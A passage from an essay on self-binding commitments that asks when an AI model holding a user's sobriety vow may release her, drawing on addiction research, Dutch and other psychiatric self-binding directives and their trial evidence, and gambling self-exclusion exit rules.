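If a bad mood can make a request for release less than fully voluntary, it can do the same to a vow. People swear off alcohol when they are hungover, sign up for daily 5 a.m. runs in a burst of enthusiasm, or ban themselves from every casino after one terrible night (see the discussion of gambling below). A holder that questions Dana's state of mind on day 40 has to explain why it didn't do so on day 1.

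One good explanation is that she could always leave. Sun compares buying a sweater that can be returned with buying the same sweater when all sales are final, which deserves more thought. An ordinary 90-day commitment is like the first purchase because Dana can end it, so the assistant can reasonably start it after one tap. "Refuse whatever I say later" is like the second. So the harder a holder makes it to leave, the more carefully it should check people when they join. A holder that accepts a drastic vow from someone in tears would be inconsistent if it then demanded calm reflection before releasing her.

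But a check at entry can't settle everything. Sun imagines a designer offering you a dress to wear, unaltered, to a gala in a year. You can learn everything about the dress today and still not know whether you will be pregnant or have different taste by then. Likewise, Jessica could watch dozens of videos of other people's jumps without learning how she would feel at the edge. Sun concludes that such consent is valid from when it is given until the person revokes it. Dana may be better informed than Jessica, since she has probably had many evenings like this one and made the vow because of them. But she can't have known on day 1 that her medication would change, or that by day 40 she would find moderation more sensible than abstinence.

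If Dana had to wait for her commitment to start, she would be without protection on the night she wants it. The assistant could instead begin refusing at once and ask her the next afternoon whether she still wants the full 90 days. That would catch most vows made during a hangover and take her a few seconds. It would also give the assistant better evidence later, because a vow she confirmed when rested is harder to dismiss as a passing mood.

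### When the holder only declines to help

Sun's argument is about what others may not do to a person without permission. Clayton needed Jessica's permission to push her, and a surgeon needs a patient's permission to cut. But the assistant doesn't need Dana's permission to decline to order wine, just as a friend doesn't need her permission to refuse to go to the shop for her. When she says "let me off", she isn't withdrawing a permission that the assistant relies on, so the argument for a lower standard doesn't apply.

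Moral risk may even favour declining. The assistant does need Dana's consent to spend her money, and if she is very drunk, that consent is doubtful. Under Sun's reasoning, the assistant should then not act, which here means not buying the wine. This is a weak reason when the bottle is cheap, since people accept much looser consent when little is at stake.

The case for a higher standard is also weaker when the assistant merely declines to help. The relevant risk is what its help would add, not the whole danger of drinking. Its help could determine whether Dana drinks if the shops are shut and Dana would otherwise go to bed, but it would make almost no difference if there is already a bottle in the kitchen. A mistake in either direction usually does less harm than it would in a hospital, so there is less reason to depart from a single standard for starting and stopping.

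None of this allows the assistant to refuse indefinitely. It would order Dana's bread without asking how she feels, and the main reason it treats wine differently is that she told it to. If she kept the right to end the 90 days and ends them with a clear head, that reason no longer applies. Refusing is also mild only while she can get wine another way. If she can't leave her flat, or if only the assistant can use her bank account, its refusal comes closer to controlling her.

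The video limit is different because the app is actively blocking a phone that belongs to Dana. Sun sets property aside, noting that people usually can't demand back what they have given away, but Dana never gave away her phone. Her case is more like one Dougherty imagines, in which Bethany lets someone cross her lawn and then withdraws permission because she wrongly suspects him of stealing her garden gnome. He must still keep off the lawn. By that rule, the app should lift the block when Dana calmly asks, whatever she said when she set it.

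Sun's argument applies in full if the holder touches or confines the person who made the commitment. Suppose Dana asks a friend to stay the night and lock the door, and at 23:40 she tells him to open it. Keeping her in goes further than declining to buy wine, and her earlier request doesn't entitle him to do it, even if she has been drinking. If she is about to drive, he may have to stop her anyway, but he can't say that she agreed to it.

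## Is relapse into an addiction a voluntary choice?

Everything so far applies whether or not Dana is addicted to alcohol. Now suppose that a doctor had diagnosed her with severe alcohol dependence before she set up the 90 days. Drinking on day 40 would then be a relapse, a return to drinking after a period without it. A friend who knows about the diagnosis might tell the assistant to ignore her request because she can't help making it.

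The friend could mean that Dana is unable to refrain from drinking, or that she can do so only with great difficulty. A sceptic might reply that she can refrain and simply prefers to drink. Soft paternalists have a strong reason to discount her request if she is unable to refrain, but the diagnosis gives them no reason to discount it if she prefers to drink. If refraining is very difficult, they have to decide how much difficulty is compatible with a voluntary choice.

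### Is the desire irresistible?

The claim that people with addictions can't refrain draws on neuroscience. Alan Leshner and George Koob wrote in 1999 that drugs "hijack" the brain. Koob and Nora Volkow link disruptions in three brain circuits to three recurring stages of addiction: bingeing and intoxication, withdrawal and low mood, and preoccupation with the next dose. *Involvement of CB1R and CB2R Ligands in Sleep Disorders and Addictive Behaviors*, a review of research on cannabis receptors, summarises their model as compulsive drug-taking and lost control. For Dana on day 40, the relevant stage would be preoccupation.

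Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, also neuroscientists, distinguish wanting a drug from liking it. They propose that repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to cues, such as the sight of a bottle. Dana could then want wine intensely even if she no longer enjoyed it much. This would explain why refusing is hard, but she may still be able to resist a very strong want.

Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013), considers two ways an irresistible desire might work. It might cause behaviour without any choice, as a tap below the knee makes the leg jerk. This doesn't fit people addicted to heroin, who plan where to get it, taking into account its availability and the risk of arrest. Or the desire might work through the person's choices while removing the ability to choose otherwise. Planning doesn't rule this out, because someone could plan how to satisfy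 a desire that she couldn't resist.

Evidence about incentives is a better test. If a desire is truly irresistible, no competing consideration should stop a person from acting on it. Yet Henden reports studies in which money worries, fear of arrest and parental responsibilities often led people to stop using heroin. Some clinics make use of this sensitivity to incentives by giving patients vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples, an approach called contingency management.

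Many people also stop without treatment. The psychologist Gene Heyman emphasises the high rates of recovery in community samples, which include people who never went to a clinic. Lee Robins found that most American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam gave it up after coming home, where the cues, the supply of heroin and the reasons to use it were different.

Animal experiments suggest the same. The philosopher Hanna Pickard's book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) takes its title from experiments in which rats had nothing to do except take the drug. When later experimenters gave rats alternatives or company, they behaved differently.

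None of this shows that refusing is easy. People who recover without help may have had milder addictions than people who seek treatment. A person who responds to a large reward may still find it extremely hard to refuse without one. Someone who stopped drinking in March may not have been able to refuse a particular drink in January. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* (2013) therefore gives up the strong version of the disease view, on which desires are irresistible, but defends a weaker one.

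Severe cases may also differ in kind. Fenton and Wiers (2016), in *Free Will, Black Swans and Addiction*, accept much of the psychologist Marc Lewis's argument that addictions are deeply learned habits. But they think some people's addictions become brain diseases, and mention Korsakoff's syndrome, a serious memory disorder associated with heavy drinking. They argue that a few such cases don't make all addictions brain diseases. If Dana had Korsakoff's syndrome, the damage to her memory would be evidence about her ability to decide, whatever the right theory of addiction is.

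Recent work has moved further from the idea of an irresistible desire without settling what should replace it. *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2025) criticises attempts to explain addiction by compulsion. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a review covering neuroscience and treatment, concludes that an addicted brain has adapted to particular conditions and can adapt again under others. According to Publishers Weekly's review of her book, Pickard rejects any single explanation of addiction because people's motives and circumstances vary so much. So Dana can probably refrain, and the remaining question is how hard it is for her.

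### Does she just prefer to drink?

Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend a "liberal" account of addiction, on which desires for drugs are simply strong, regular appetites. According to *Savulescu and Foddy: A Liberal Account of Addiction*, a University at Buffalo blog post, they also claim that we don't know whether people with addictions value anything more than satisfying those appetites, or whether they use drugs autonomously. On this account, the assistant can't assume from Dana's diagnosis that sobriety matters more to her than wine.

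The account rightly takes people's choices seriously, but it goes wrong if it treats every choice as proof of a preference. *Pleasure and Addiction* points out that if all deliberate action aims at a reward by definition, saying that people take drugs for the reward tells us nothing about them. Dana's request shows that something moves her to ask for wine, but not that she would still rank wine above the 90 days after thinking about both.

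Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, adds that addictive cravings differ from ordinary appetites in intensity, duration and recurrence. Most people with addictions have earnestly tried to stop more than once and failed. Someone who really ranked the drug above everything else would have little reason to keep trying. People who keep trying seem better described as able to stop only with great difficulty than as able to stop but preferring not to.

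The preference account fits Dana's change of mind better. Her doctor may think that drinking in moderation is reckless, given her diagnosis, but she could decide to do it without any craving.

### Losing control over time

In *How Addicts Lose Control*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people with addictions control their behaviour but not the mental states that direct it, which shift in response to cues. Dana might walk past a bar, come to see a drink as a good idea, and then pursue it deliberately and competently, without having controlled the change of mind.

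Levy's *Addiction: The Belief Oscillation Hypothesis* (2018) explains these shifts as changes in belief, where other accounts rely mainly on strong desires. The shifts damage what he calls extended agency, the ability to carry out plans and follow one conception of a good life over time. In *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006) he argues that addiction impairs autonomy for this reason. His view is compatible with the evidence on incentives, because a new reward can change what someone does even if cues keep changing what she thinks best.

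A standard formula for how people value delayed rewards shows how this could happen. Krieger reports that people with addictions undervalue later rewards more than usual when a drug is available sooner. In hyperbolic discounting, the present value *V* of a reward worth *A* after a delay *D* is

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where a larger *k* means greater impatience. Suppose that a drink is worth 40 to Dana and a clear-headed morning, ten hours later, is worth 100. If *k* is 0.2 per hour, then at the moment of choice the drink is worth 40 and the morning only 100 / (1 + 0.2 × 10), or about 33, so she drinks. A day earlier, the drink is worth about 7 to her and the morning about 13, so she plans to stay sober. If *k* were 0.1, the morning would be worth 50 at the moment of choice, and she would keep to her plan.

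The numbers are invented, but they show how someone can sincerely plan every afternoon to stay sober and sincerely want to drink every night. They don't show that the night-time choice is involuntary, since a person can voluntarily prefer the present to the future. The reversal matters because Dana herself rejects that preference for most of the day.

Levy's account also limits what the assistant can learn by asking Dana. If cues change what she believes, and not just what she feels like doing, she may sincerely say at 23:40 that the 90 days were a mistake, but her answer would be poor evidence of a change of mind. A decision she has held for a week, through evenings with cues and mornings without them, is much better evidence.

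### Consenting to prescribed heroin

The closest philosophical test of these accounts comes from medicine. Several countries have run trials in which doctors give pharmaceutical heroin to people whom other treatments have failed. Krieger cites a 2012 review in which heroin compared favourably with methadone and morphine on staying in treatment, street drug use, health and crime. Participants must consent voluntarily, but it isn't obvious that someone addicted to heroin can freely accept an offer of it. Both sides of this debate assume that the person is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal when deciding.

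Louis Charland argued in 2002 that researchers running heroin trials should presume people addicted to the drug incompetent to consent unless proven otherwise. He held that addiction by its nature removes the ability to resist heroin and leads people to exaggerate its benefits and ignore its risks. He thought the trials might still continue if someone else consented on the participant's behalf, or if researchers lowered the usual standard of competence.

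Foddy and Savulescu (2006), in *Addiction and Autonomy*, reply that only an irresistible force would make the choice non-autonomous, and that heroin isn't one. They conclude that a sober person addicted to heroin must count as competent. They also don't think the offer of heroin is coercive, since anyone who turns it down can carry on as before.

Henden thinks both sides ask the wrong question. Someone who is literally unable to turn down a prestigious, well-paid job may still accept it voluntarily, because she likes it. A robbery victim might be able to refuse, for example to prevent some greater harm, yet she doesn't hand over her money voluntarily. Following the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, Henden says that a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. This holds even if the belief is false, as when the robbery is a prank.

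This argument supports consent at first. Even if a person can't resist heroin, she can refuse the trial and buy heroin on the street, so the desire alone doesn't force her to sign. But Henden then considers people who have been addicted for years. They may find life on the street unbearable and, after many failed attempts, believe that they can't quit. If so, they may join the trial because it looks like the only way left. On his definition, that belief makes their consent non-voluntary even if it's false.

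Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, therefore recommend assessing each person individually. Presuming that nobody can consent would leave some people on the street who would be safer in a clinic, while presuming that everybody can might deprive others of a chance at abstinence. They mention that only a third of the people offered a choice in Swiss trials joined. Since the rest turned down free heroin, this is some evidence against Charland. However, they were refusing a place in a trial, not necessarily heroin itself, and some may have preferred their usual supply to regular appointments.

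Henden's definition seems too strict as a general test of consent. A cancer patient who accepts chemotherapy because the alternative is death has no other acceptable option either, and doctors rightly accept her consent. Feinberg's standard for the prisoner offered a risky experiment works better, because it judges the choice against the options the person has. The lack of options can still be unjust. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, about a Canadian trial, asks whether consent is free of duress when research is a person's only legal source of heroin. That pressure comes from the law, so it would exist even if addiction did not impair the person's judgement.

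Henden's point about beliefs is more useful for Dana. If she tells the assistant "I can't get through tonight without a drink", she may be expressing a false belief about what she can do, and ignorance of one's options is on Feinberg's list. She has got through 39 nights, and a holder could remind her of that without arguing about whether sobriety is worthwhile. If she answers "I know I can, but I don't want to", she no longer has the false belief.

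Against Charland, Krieger notes that people with addictions keep caring about their health, their independence and the people close to them. Someone who injects xylazine, a drug that causes severe wounds, still wants the wounds treated. Against Charland's opponents Foddy and Savulescu, Krieger says that addiction makes control unreliable even though it doesn't abolish it. He proposes that addiction impairs the choice between using and not using, but not the choice between comparable sources of the drug. If someone had to choose between a small bag of strong heroin and a large bag of weaker heroin containing the same total dose, addiction wouldn't push her towards either.

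This is a good argument for letting people consent to prescribed heroin, but it doesn't show that Dana's request for wine tonight is voluntary enough. She is choosing between drinking and not drinking, which is the choice Krieger thinks addiction impairs. His argument does support taking her word about which clinic or medicine she prefers.

Timing also matters. Krieger recommends obtaining consent when a person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal, and warns that the prospect of an immediate dose can distort a decision. So Dana's request to end the 90 days from next Monday is better evidence of what she wants than the same request made with a bottle in her basket.

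### How much difficulty is too much?

English courts have had to decide this question about alcohol. *Problems of Control* (2018) describes the case of Ms X, a young woman with anorexia and severe alcohol dependence. Her drinking was damaging her liver, and she knew that it could kill her. The judge found that she had the capacity to decide about drinking but not about treatment for anorexia. The medical experts said that she chose when and how much to drink and considered the calories in alcohol.

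*Problems of Control* finds this puzzling, because it was her fear of gaining weight that undermined her capacity to decide about food. The courts also seem to have used two meanings of "compulsion". In anorexia cases, they accept that someone can make a choice and still be compelled, if she has severe difficulty weighing the risks and benefits. With alcohol, they may have treated any sign of choice as enough to show capacity.

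The article considers two justifications for forcing treatment on people with anorexia but not on people with alcohol dependence. One is that anorexia is more dangerous, but diseases caused directly by alcohol killed 7,327 people in the UK in 2016. The other is that forced treatment might not work for alcohol dependence, but there are similar doubts about it for anorexia. The article suggests that judgements about the two conditions explain the difference, which is plausible because many people see drinking as self-indulgence and anorexia as suffering.

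The wider meaning of "compulsion" suits soft paternalism better, because voluntariness comes in degrees and severe difficulty can reduce it without removing all choice. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett defines compulsion as motivation that largely resists both the person's values and common techniques of self-control. If Dana has tried calling a friend, going for a walk and waiting an hour, and the craving has overwhelmed every attempt, her case is much closer to compulsion than that of someone who has tried nothing.

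But even under the wider meaning, not every struggle should count as an incapacity. Feinberg's weak-willed smoker, for example, need not be acting under compulsion. Difficulty counts only if it is severe, and a holder needs more evidence of that than the fact that the smoker gave in.

### What counts on Feinberg's list

Addiction itself isn't on Feinberg's list of things that make a choice less voluntary, though several conditions that often come with it are.

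**Intoxication** is the clearest case, because he names alcohol. If Dana has already had several glasses, they may be impairing her judgement about having more, though one glass may make little difference.

Withdrawal can bring pain and agitation, both on the list. It can also press someone to choose a drug as the lesser evil, and the list includes evils that come from nature. But the pressure varies. Henden reports that some people compare heroin withdrawal to a bad flu, and that many go through it on purpose to lower their tolerance. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses an argument that patients revived from an opioid overdose may meet the usual criteria for capacity and still refuse further care non-autonomously. So passing a test of understanding doesn't always show that a choice is free of pressure.

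However, drinking to stop the shaking may be as sensible a choice as taking an aspirin for a headache. The person needs medical help, because sudden withdrawal from alcohol can be dangerous and a holder who only refused the request could do serious harm. Dana would be past acute withdrawal after 40 days without a drink, but someone asking on day 2 might not be.

**Strong craving** is the hardest to classify. Feinberg doesn't name it, though it could count as a powerful passion or, in extreme cases, as a compulsive choice. It should count against voluntariness when it is so intense that Dana can't keep anything else in mind, but not merely because she badly wants a drink, since Feinberg doesn't count every strong passion. Craving passes, as intoxication does, so its effect on her choice tonight is little evidence of whether her choice on Sunday afternoon is voluntary.

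A **diagnosis** is different because it describes a pattern over months or years. Dana has the same diagnosis when she is craving a drink, when she is asleep, and when she spends a week calmly considering moderation. In *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015), Levy accepts that addiction impairs autonomy but argues that it does so only in certain circumstances. If the diagnosis settled the matter, Dana would lack the capacity to decide about alcohol at any time, including when she set up the 90 days.

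The diagnosis is still relevant to a release check. It makes a return to heavy drinking more likely, so by Feinberg's first rule a holder should require a more voluntary choice from Dana than from someone who gave up wine for a bet. It also makes craving a more likely explanation for a request at 23:40, which is a reason to look more carefully. But if Dana is sober, calm and clear about the risks, her diagnosis adds no evidence that the choice isn't hers.

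## What happens when psychiatric patients bind their future selves?

Some psychiatric disorders also come and go, and an episode can disturb a person's judgement far more than a craving. Someone with bipolar disorder may be well for years, then become manic, run up debts and tell her doctors she has never felt better. If this has happened to her before, she may want the doctors to ignore her refusal the next time she turns down treatment.

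In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states, while well, what care she wants in a later crisis in which she may lose decision-making capacity. She might name a drug that helps her, refuse one that doesn't, or choose someone to speak for her. In a self-binding directive, she also consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that she can't revoke this consent in the circumstances for which she wrote it. This makes the directive a Ulysses contract, with the clinicians as holders.

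### How the Dutch scheme works

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. It introduced the law in 2008 and replaced it in 2020. Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, and a patient leaflet from the Dutch provider GGZ Oost Brabant describe the procedure:

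1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. An independent expert checks that she understands it and can foresee its consequences.
2. She sets out the circumstances that should trigger compulsory care, the care she wants, how long it may last, how long the directive is valid and whom to contact.
3. When those circumstances arise, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge decides whether to authorise treatment.
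4. To change or revoke the directive, she has to meet the same conditions as when she made it.

According to *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, a Dutch judge normally authorises compulsory care only as a last resort, when a mental disorder creates a risk of harm. A self-binding directive can let clinicians act sooner. For *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients who had directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. One psychiatrist described a patient who had chosen triggers for compulsory care that would apply before he became dangerous, because once he was dangerous it would be too late to help him much.

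The interviews also show how much the wording of a trigger matters. One woman's directive calls for immediate admission and medication if she develops manic symptoms, or if she reduces or stops her medication. Anyone who knows what she is taking can tell whether she has stopped, but deciding what counts as a manic symptom takes judgement. Another patient, whose directive permits "a bit of excitement", admitted that it is hard to tell when normal excitement becomes the start of an episode. In a third case, a patient's sister rang to say things were going badly. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear the sister was right.

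The safeguards can also delay treatment that is meant to come early. A comparison of three European countries, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, notes that Dutch authorisation can take more than four weeks, while a patient can deteriorate within days. Few Dutch patients have made a directive, and clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster procedure, in which the psychiatrist and a person the patient trusts would apply together. A judge would still decide, but within 24 hours and after hearing the patient.

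### Revoking a directive while unwell

German law has no special provision for self-binding, but it makes ordinary advance directives very strong. A patient's advance refusal of treatment is binding even if a court has committed her to hospital, and she can revoke it without any formality. Gloeckler and colleagues think letting her revoke it so easily makes sense, because refusing treatment carries a high risk and a patient who revokes her refusal is agreeing to care.

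The Dutch rule makes it hard to withdraw a request for treatment, and the German rule makes it easy to withdraw a refusal, so both make it easier for patients to receive treatment. If an unwell patient could cancel a self-binding directive as easily as a German patient can cancel a refusal, the directive would fail when she wanted it to work. Doctors could then treat her against her will only on the ordinary legal grounds, such as danger to herself or others.

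Other laws allow doctors to set aside even what the patient wrote while well. In Switzerland, once a patient is involuntarily committed, doctors only have to take her directive into account, although her refusals of non-psychiatric treatment keep their full force. Vermont let the state ask a court to override directives in which committed psychiatric patients had refused medication. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a US federal appeals court held that this discriminated against people with mental illness, since other patients' directives were not subject to the same procedure. The court protected earlier refusals from the state, but it did not decide whether a hospital may enforce an earlier request for treatment against the patient's later refusal, which is the problem that the Dutch law addresses.

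England and Wales are moving towards wider use of directives. The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, seven years after an independent review led by the psychiatrist Simon Wessely (Royal College of Psychiatrists, *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent*, 2026). According to *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act 2025*, a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, NHS England and integrated care boards, which plan local health services in England, will have to help patients write "advance choice documents" when these bodies consider it appropriate. Health boards in Wales will have a similar duty.

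That duty was not in force when the Act became law. Rethink Mental Illness' *The Mental Health Act 2025*, a charity's guide, reports that the government plans to phase in the main reforms over ten years, starting in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, clinicians must follow the Mental Health Act 1983. The new duty is to help people record their choices, a much smaller step than the Dutch power to treat patients over their objections.

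### What the trials measured

The main trials of advance directives have tested whether they reduce compulsory admissions. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, ran one in Lyon, Paris and Marseille with 394 adults who had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. All of them had gone into hospital under compulsion within the past year, and all had the capacity to decide whether to join. The researchers randomly offered half of them a directive form and the help of a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental distress whose job is to support others. The other half received their usual care and information about directives. The results after 12 months were:

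| | Offered a peer worker (196 people) | Usual care (198 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a directive | 54.6% | 7.1% |
| Used a directive in a crisis | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| Had a compulsory admission | 27.0% | 39.9% |
| Had any psychiatric admission | 35.7% | 39.9% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the odds of compulsory admission among people who received the offer were 0.58 times those in usual care, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.37 to 0.92. The difference in overall admissions was small enough to be chance. Everyone admitted in usual care was admitted compulsorily at least once, while 17 of the 70 people admitted in the offer group went in only voluntarily. So the offer seems to have made some people more willing to accept admission, and may not have prevented many crises.

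The directives probably don't explain the whole difference. The group offered peer workers had 26 fewer people with compulsory admissions, but clinicians followed a directive in only 22 cases, and not all of those patients would otherwise have faced compulsion. Planning for a crisis, or talking to someone who had been through one, may have helped too. The group offered peer workers also reported fewer symptoms and greater empowerment and recovery, but this evidence is weaker because everyone knew who was in which group and about a third of participants missed the final interview.

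Tinland and colleagues report that a 2019 meta-analysis of five other trials, by Molyneaux and colleagues, also found that advance statements reduced the risk of compulsory admission, by 25 per cent compared with usual care. They cite a 2006 trial by Swanson and colleagues as evidence that patients need help completing directives, and the French completion rates support this.

However, the French directives had no formal legal framework, and patients in the trial did not bind themselves to accept compulsory treatment. The trial therefore supports planning ahead with help, but provides little evidence about whether making a plan irrevocable is useful.

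### Why patients want to be bound

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK invited the 20,134 people on its mailing list to complete a survey about planning their care. One question was whether a person's plan should stand "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 77 per cent thought this was definitely or probably a good idea. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of these 565, 82 per cent were in favour, 7 per cent were ambivalent and 12 per cent were against.

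Among those in favour, 89 per cent said illness distorts their thinking. Many described a definite change, as if they became a different person. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner. One respondent who already used such an arrangement wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Opponents most often raised practical worries, such as changing their minds and forgetting to update the plan. But 40 per cent of them argued that their thinking was still valid when they were ill. One wrote that mania made them happy and productive, and expected a psychiatrist to press them to sign up for treatment they didn't want. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed the right to make bad decisions.

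The survey probably overstates the support for self-binding. Only about 5.6 per cent of the people on the mailing list completed it or a parallel survey for carers, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier analysis of the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was linked to trust in mental health services, so people with little trust in them may have been less willing both to answer the survey and to support self-binding. Still, the survey shows that many patients, including some who have experienced compulsory treatment, want this option for themselves. Even unanimous support would be no reason to bind someone who values being manic.

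### When capacity survives the episode

The most serious objection is that a patient may still have decision-making capacity when clinicians act on her directive. The accounts discussed earlier largely agree that the directive should govern if she has lost capacity, but they disagree if she still has it. Ronald Dworkin would respect her present refusal, while Feinberg would enforce the directive if she had voluntarily given up the right to revoke it.

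Gergel and colleagues reply that respondents described a clear shift into impaired thinking, and that only 12 of the 565 worried about clinicians acting before capacity was lost. This is good evidence about severe episodes, but a directive is most useful at the start of an episode, before the damage is done. The patient who couldn't tell ordinary excitement from the start of an episode was describing this period. People may remember a full-blown mania as a different state of mind without being able to say which day it began. Earlier intervention can prevent more harm, but it is also more likely to override someone who can still decide for herself.

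Clinicians could wait for clear signs that the patient has lost capacity, but they might then act too late. The law could instead allow treatment regardless of capacity. Gergel and colleagues call this the most controversial proposal, and most of their respondents seemed to assume that loss of capacity was what justified overruling them. A patient who wants clinicians to act while she still has capacity should at least have said so explicitly, because a general wish for help "when I'm ill" doesn't show that she meant this.

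Another objection is that consent to coercion may result from pressure. A psychiatrist has power over the patient he drafts the directive with, and relatives may want her in hospital for their own peace of mind. One survey respondent described their family as "very controlling". The independent capacity check reduces the risk, but a person can understand a document and still sign it to please someone. Van Melle and colleagues heard about a woman with an intellectual disability whose partner and clinicians were supposed to check each other's influence on her directive. Peer workers may be better placed to help, since they have less authority over the patient than her psychiatrist.

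Triggers can also be misread, and circumstances can differ from what the patient imagined. Her preferred hospital may have no beds, or the drug she named may be unavailable. The people interviewed in the Dutch study were more troubled by these failures, and by disappointment when clinicians didn't follow the directive, than by the philosophical objections. That is some reassurance about the objections, though the study could only include people who had chosen directives and professionals who had worked with them.

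### Is an enforced plan still the patient's own?

Some philosophers doubt that a person held to a plan is exercising autonomy. Radoilska (2012), in *Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements*, responds by comparing self-binding with ordinary planning. Someone who tends to spend weekends doing nothing might buy a cinema ticket on Tuesday to make sure she goes out on Saturday. Such a commitment can serve two purposes. "Trailblazing" gives people an option they wouldn't otherwise have, as when Odysseus hears the Sirens and survives. "Character-building" changes the kind of person they become, so that after enough Saturdays the ticket buyer may go out without needing a ticket.

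Radoilska thinks psychiatric commitments can do both. Her example is Kay Redfield Jamison, an expert on bipolar disorder who also has it. Jamison specified when others could treat her against her will, and learned to spot the warning signs so well that nobody had to enforce the arrangement over the next two decades.

Theo van Willigenburg and Patrick Delaere object that people in Jamison's position aren't governing themselves. If the arrangement is enforced, they go along with the plan only because they can no longer get out of it. Radoilska replies that every successful plan closes off alternatives, so this can't be a problem only with self-binding. She makes a similar reply to Jaworska, who would often put the present wishes of someone with dementia ahead of an old directive. If later selves generally had such a claim, others could interfere with anybody's plans in order to protect the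 person they might become.

These replies show that making a directive can be an autonomous act, but not that others may enforce it. Nobody forces the person with the cinema ticket to go to the film, and forced medication needs a stronger justification than avoiding a wasted ticket. Radoilska also says that autonomy gives earlier commitments priority over later ones. This is plausible when an episode of illness interferes with a plan, but not when someone calmly reconsiders it. A patient who spends a month, while well, deciding that she can live with her manias is also taking charge of her life. The Dutch rule lets her revoke the directive then, but if revoking it means repeating the whole procedure, she may still be bound when the next episode comes.

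Radoilska adds that mental disorder alone is no reason to presume that a person's choices aren't autonomous. She makes this point in defence of directives, but it applies equally to a later refusal.

### Triggers for everyday commitments

Dana could borrow the idea of naming triggers in advance. When she sets up the 90 days, she might tell the assistant to question any request for release she makes after ten at night or after drinking. She knows her bad evenings better than the assistant does, just as the patients in the Dutch study know their early signs. If she chooses the triggers herself, the assistant also doesn't have to decide which moods make her unfit to choose.

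Good triggers leave little to interpretation. "After ten at night" is like stopping medication, because the assistant can check it, while "when I'm not myself" is as vague as "a bit of excitement". An assistant that only receives text may not know whether Dana has been drinking, so that trigger partly depends on her honesty. Even a clear trigger will catch some requests that it shouldn't. Dana may have thought about moderation all week and happen to ask at 22:15. Catching her request matters little if the assistant only asks her a question, but much more if it refuses her until day 90.

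Other features of the Dutch scheme would also suit her. She could set an expiry date and name a contact, such as her sister, who might notice a bad week before she does. She could revise the triggers after a difficult night, much as one Dutch patient improved her directive after each episode. For the video limit, these steps would cause her more trouble than the videos do.

The power to confine or medicate someone does not extend to an app or a friend. In psychiatry, that power comes with an independent check of capacity, a second psychiatrist and a judge, because a mistake can deprive a person of her liberty. Dana's assistant has none of these safeguards and couldn't arrange them at 23:40. It also can't assess her capacity as a clinician would, and a craving or a bad mood is rarely comparable to psychosis. Meeting a trigger therefore shows only that she has asked in circumstances she warned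 about. Under her own instructions, this gives the assistant a reason to ask what has changed, but it doesn't show that she is unable to decide.

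## How do gambling self-exclusion schemes let people back in?

Gambling companies and regulators hold far more people to their earlier wishes than Dutch psychiatrists do, and with far fewer formal steps. In self-exclusion, a gambler asks a casino, a betting firm or a national register to refuse their business for months, years or indefinitely. Staff or software check people's identity at the door or at login and turn the gambler away. By 1 December 2025, 53,308 Australians had signed up to BetStop, the national register for online and telephone betting, according to Eccles's *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (2025), written for the Australian government.

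Many schemes begin as Ulysses contracts. For a minimum period, the holder of the commitment ignores every request for release. After that, the scheme becomes an ordinary commitment that the gambler can leave, usually by meeting some condition. These conditions are release checks, and thousands of people have gone through them.

### Six sets of exit rules

The British register, Gamstop, and the Australian register, BetStop, publish their own rules. *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany* (Meyer, 2025) describes the rules of OASIS, the German register. *Self-exclusion from gambling* (Kraus, Loy and colleagues, 2022) compares seven jurisdictions and is the source for the rules in Victoria and Massachusetts. *Efficacy of a Voluntary Self-exclusion Reinstatement Tutorial for Problem Gamblers* (Turner, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes Ontario's rules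 as they stood in 2016. The rules in Victoria, Massachusetts and Ontario may have changed since.

| Scheme | Terms on offer | Earliest exit | Who lifts the ban | What the person must do | Does the ban end by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, gaming machines (2022) | 6, 12, 18 or 24 months | After 6 months, even from a longer term | Industry body | Attend a new interview, show written evidence of counselling about leaving, sign a deed | Early exit is only on request |
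| Germany, OASIS | 1 year or more, or at least 3 months if the person asks for less | End of the minimum | Darmstadt Regional Council, a public authority | Apply in writing | No |
| Britain, Gamstop | 6 months, 1 year or 5 years | End of the chosen term | Gamstop | Get a code from the online account, then phone between 10:00 and 20:00 | No, it runs for seven more years |
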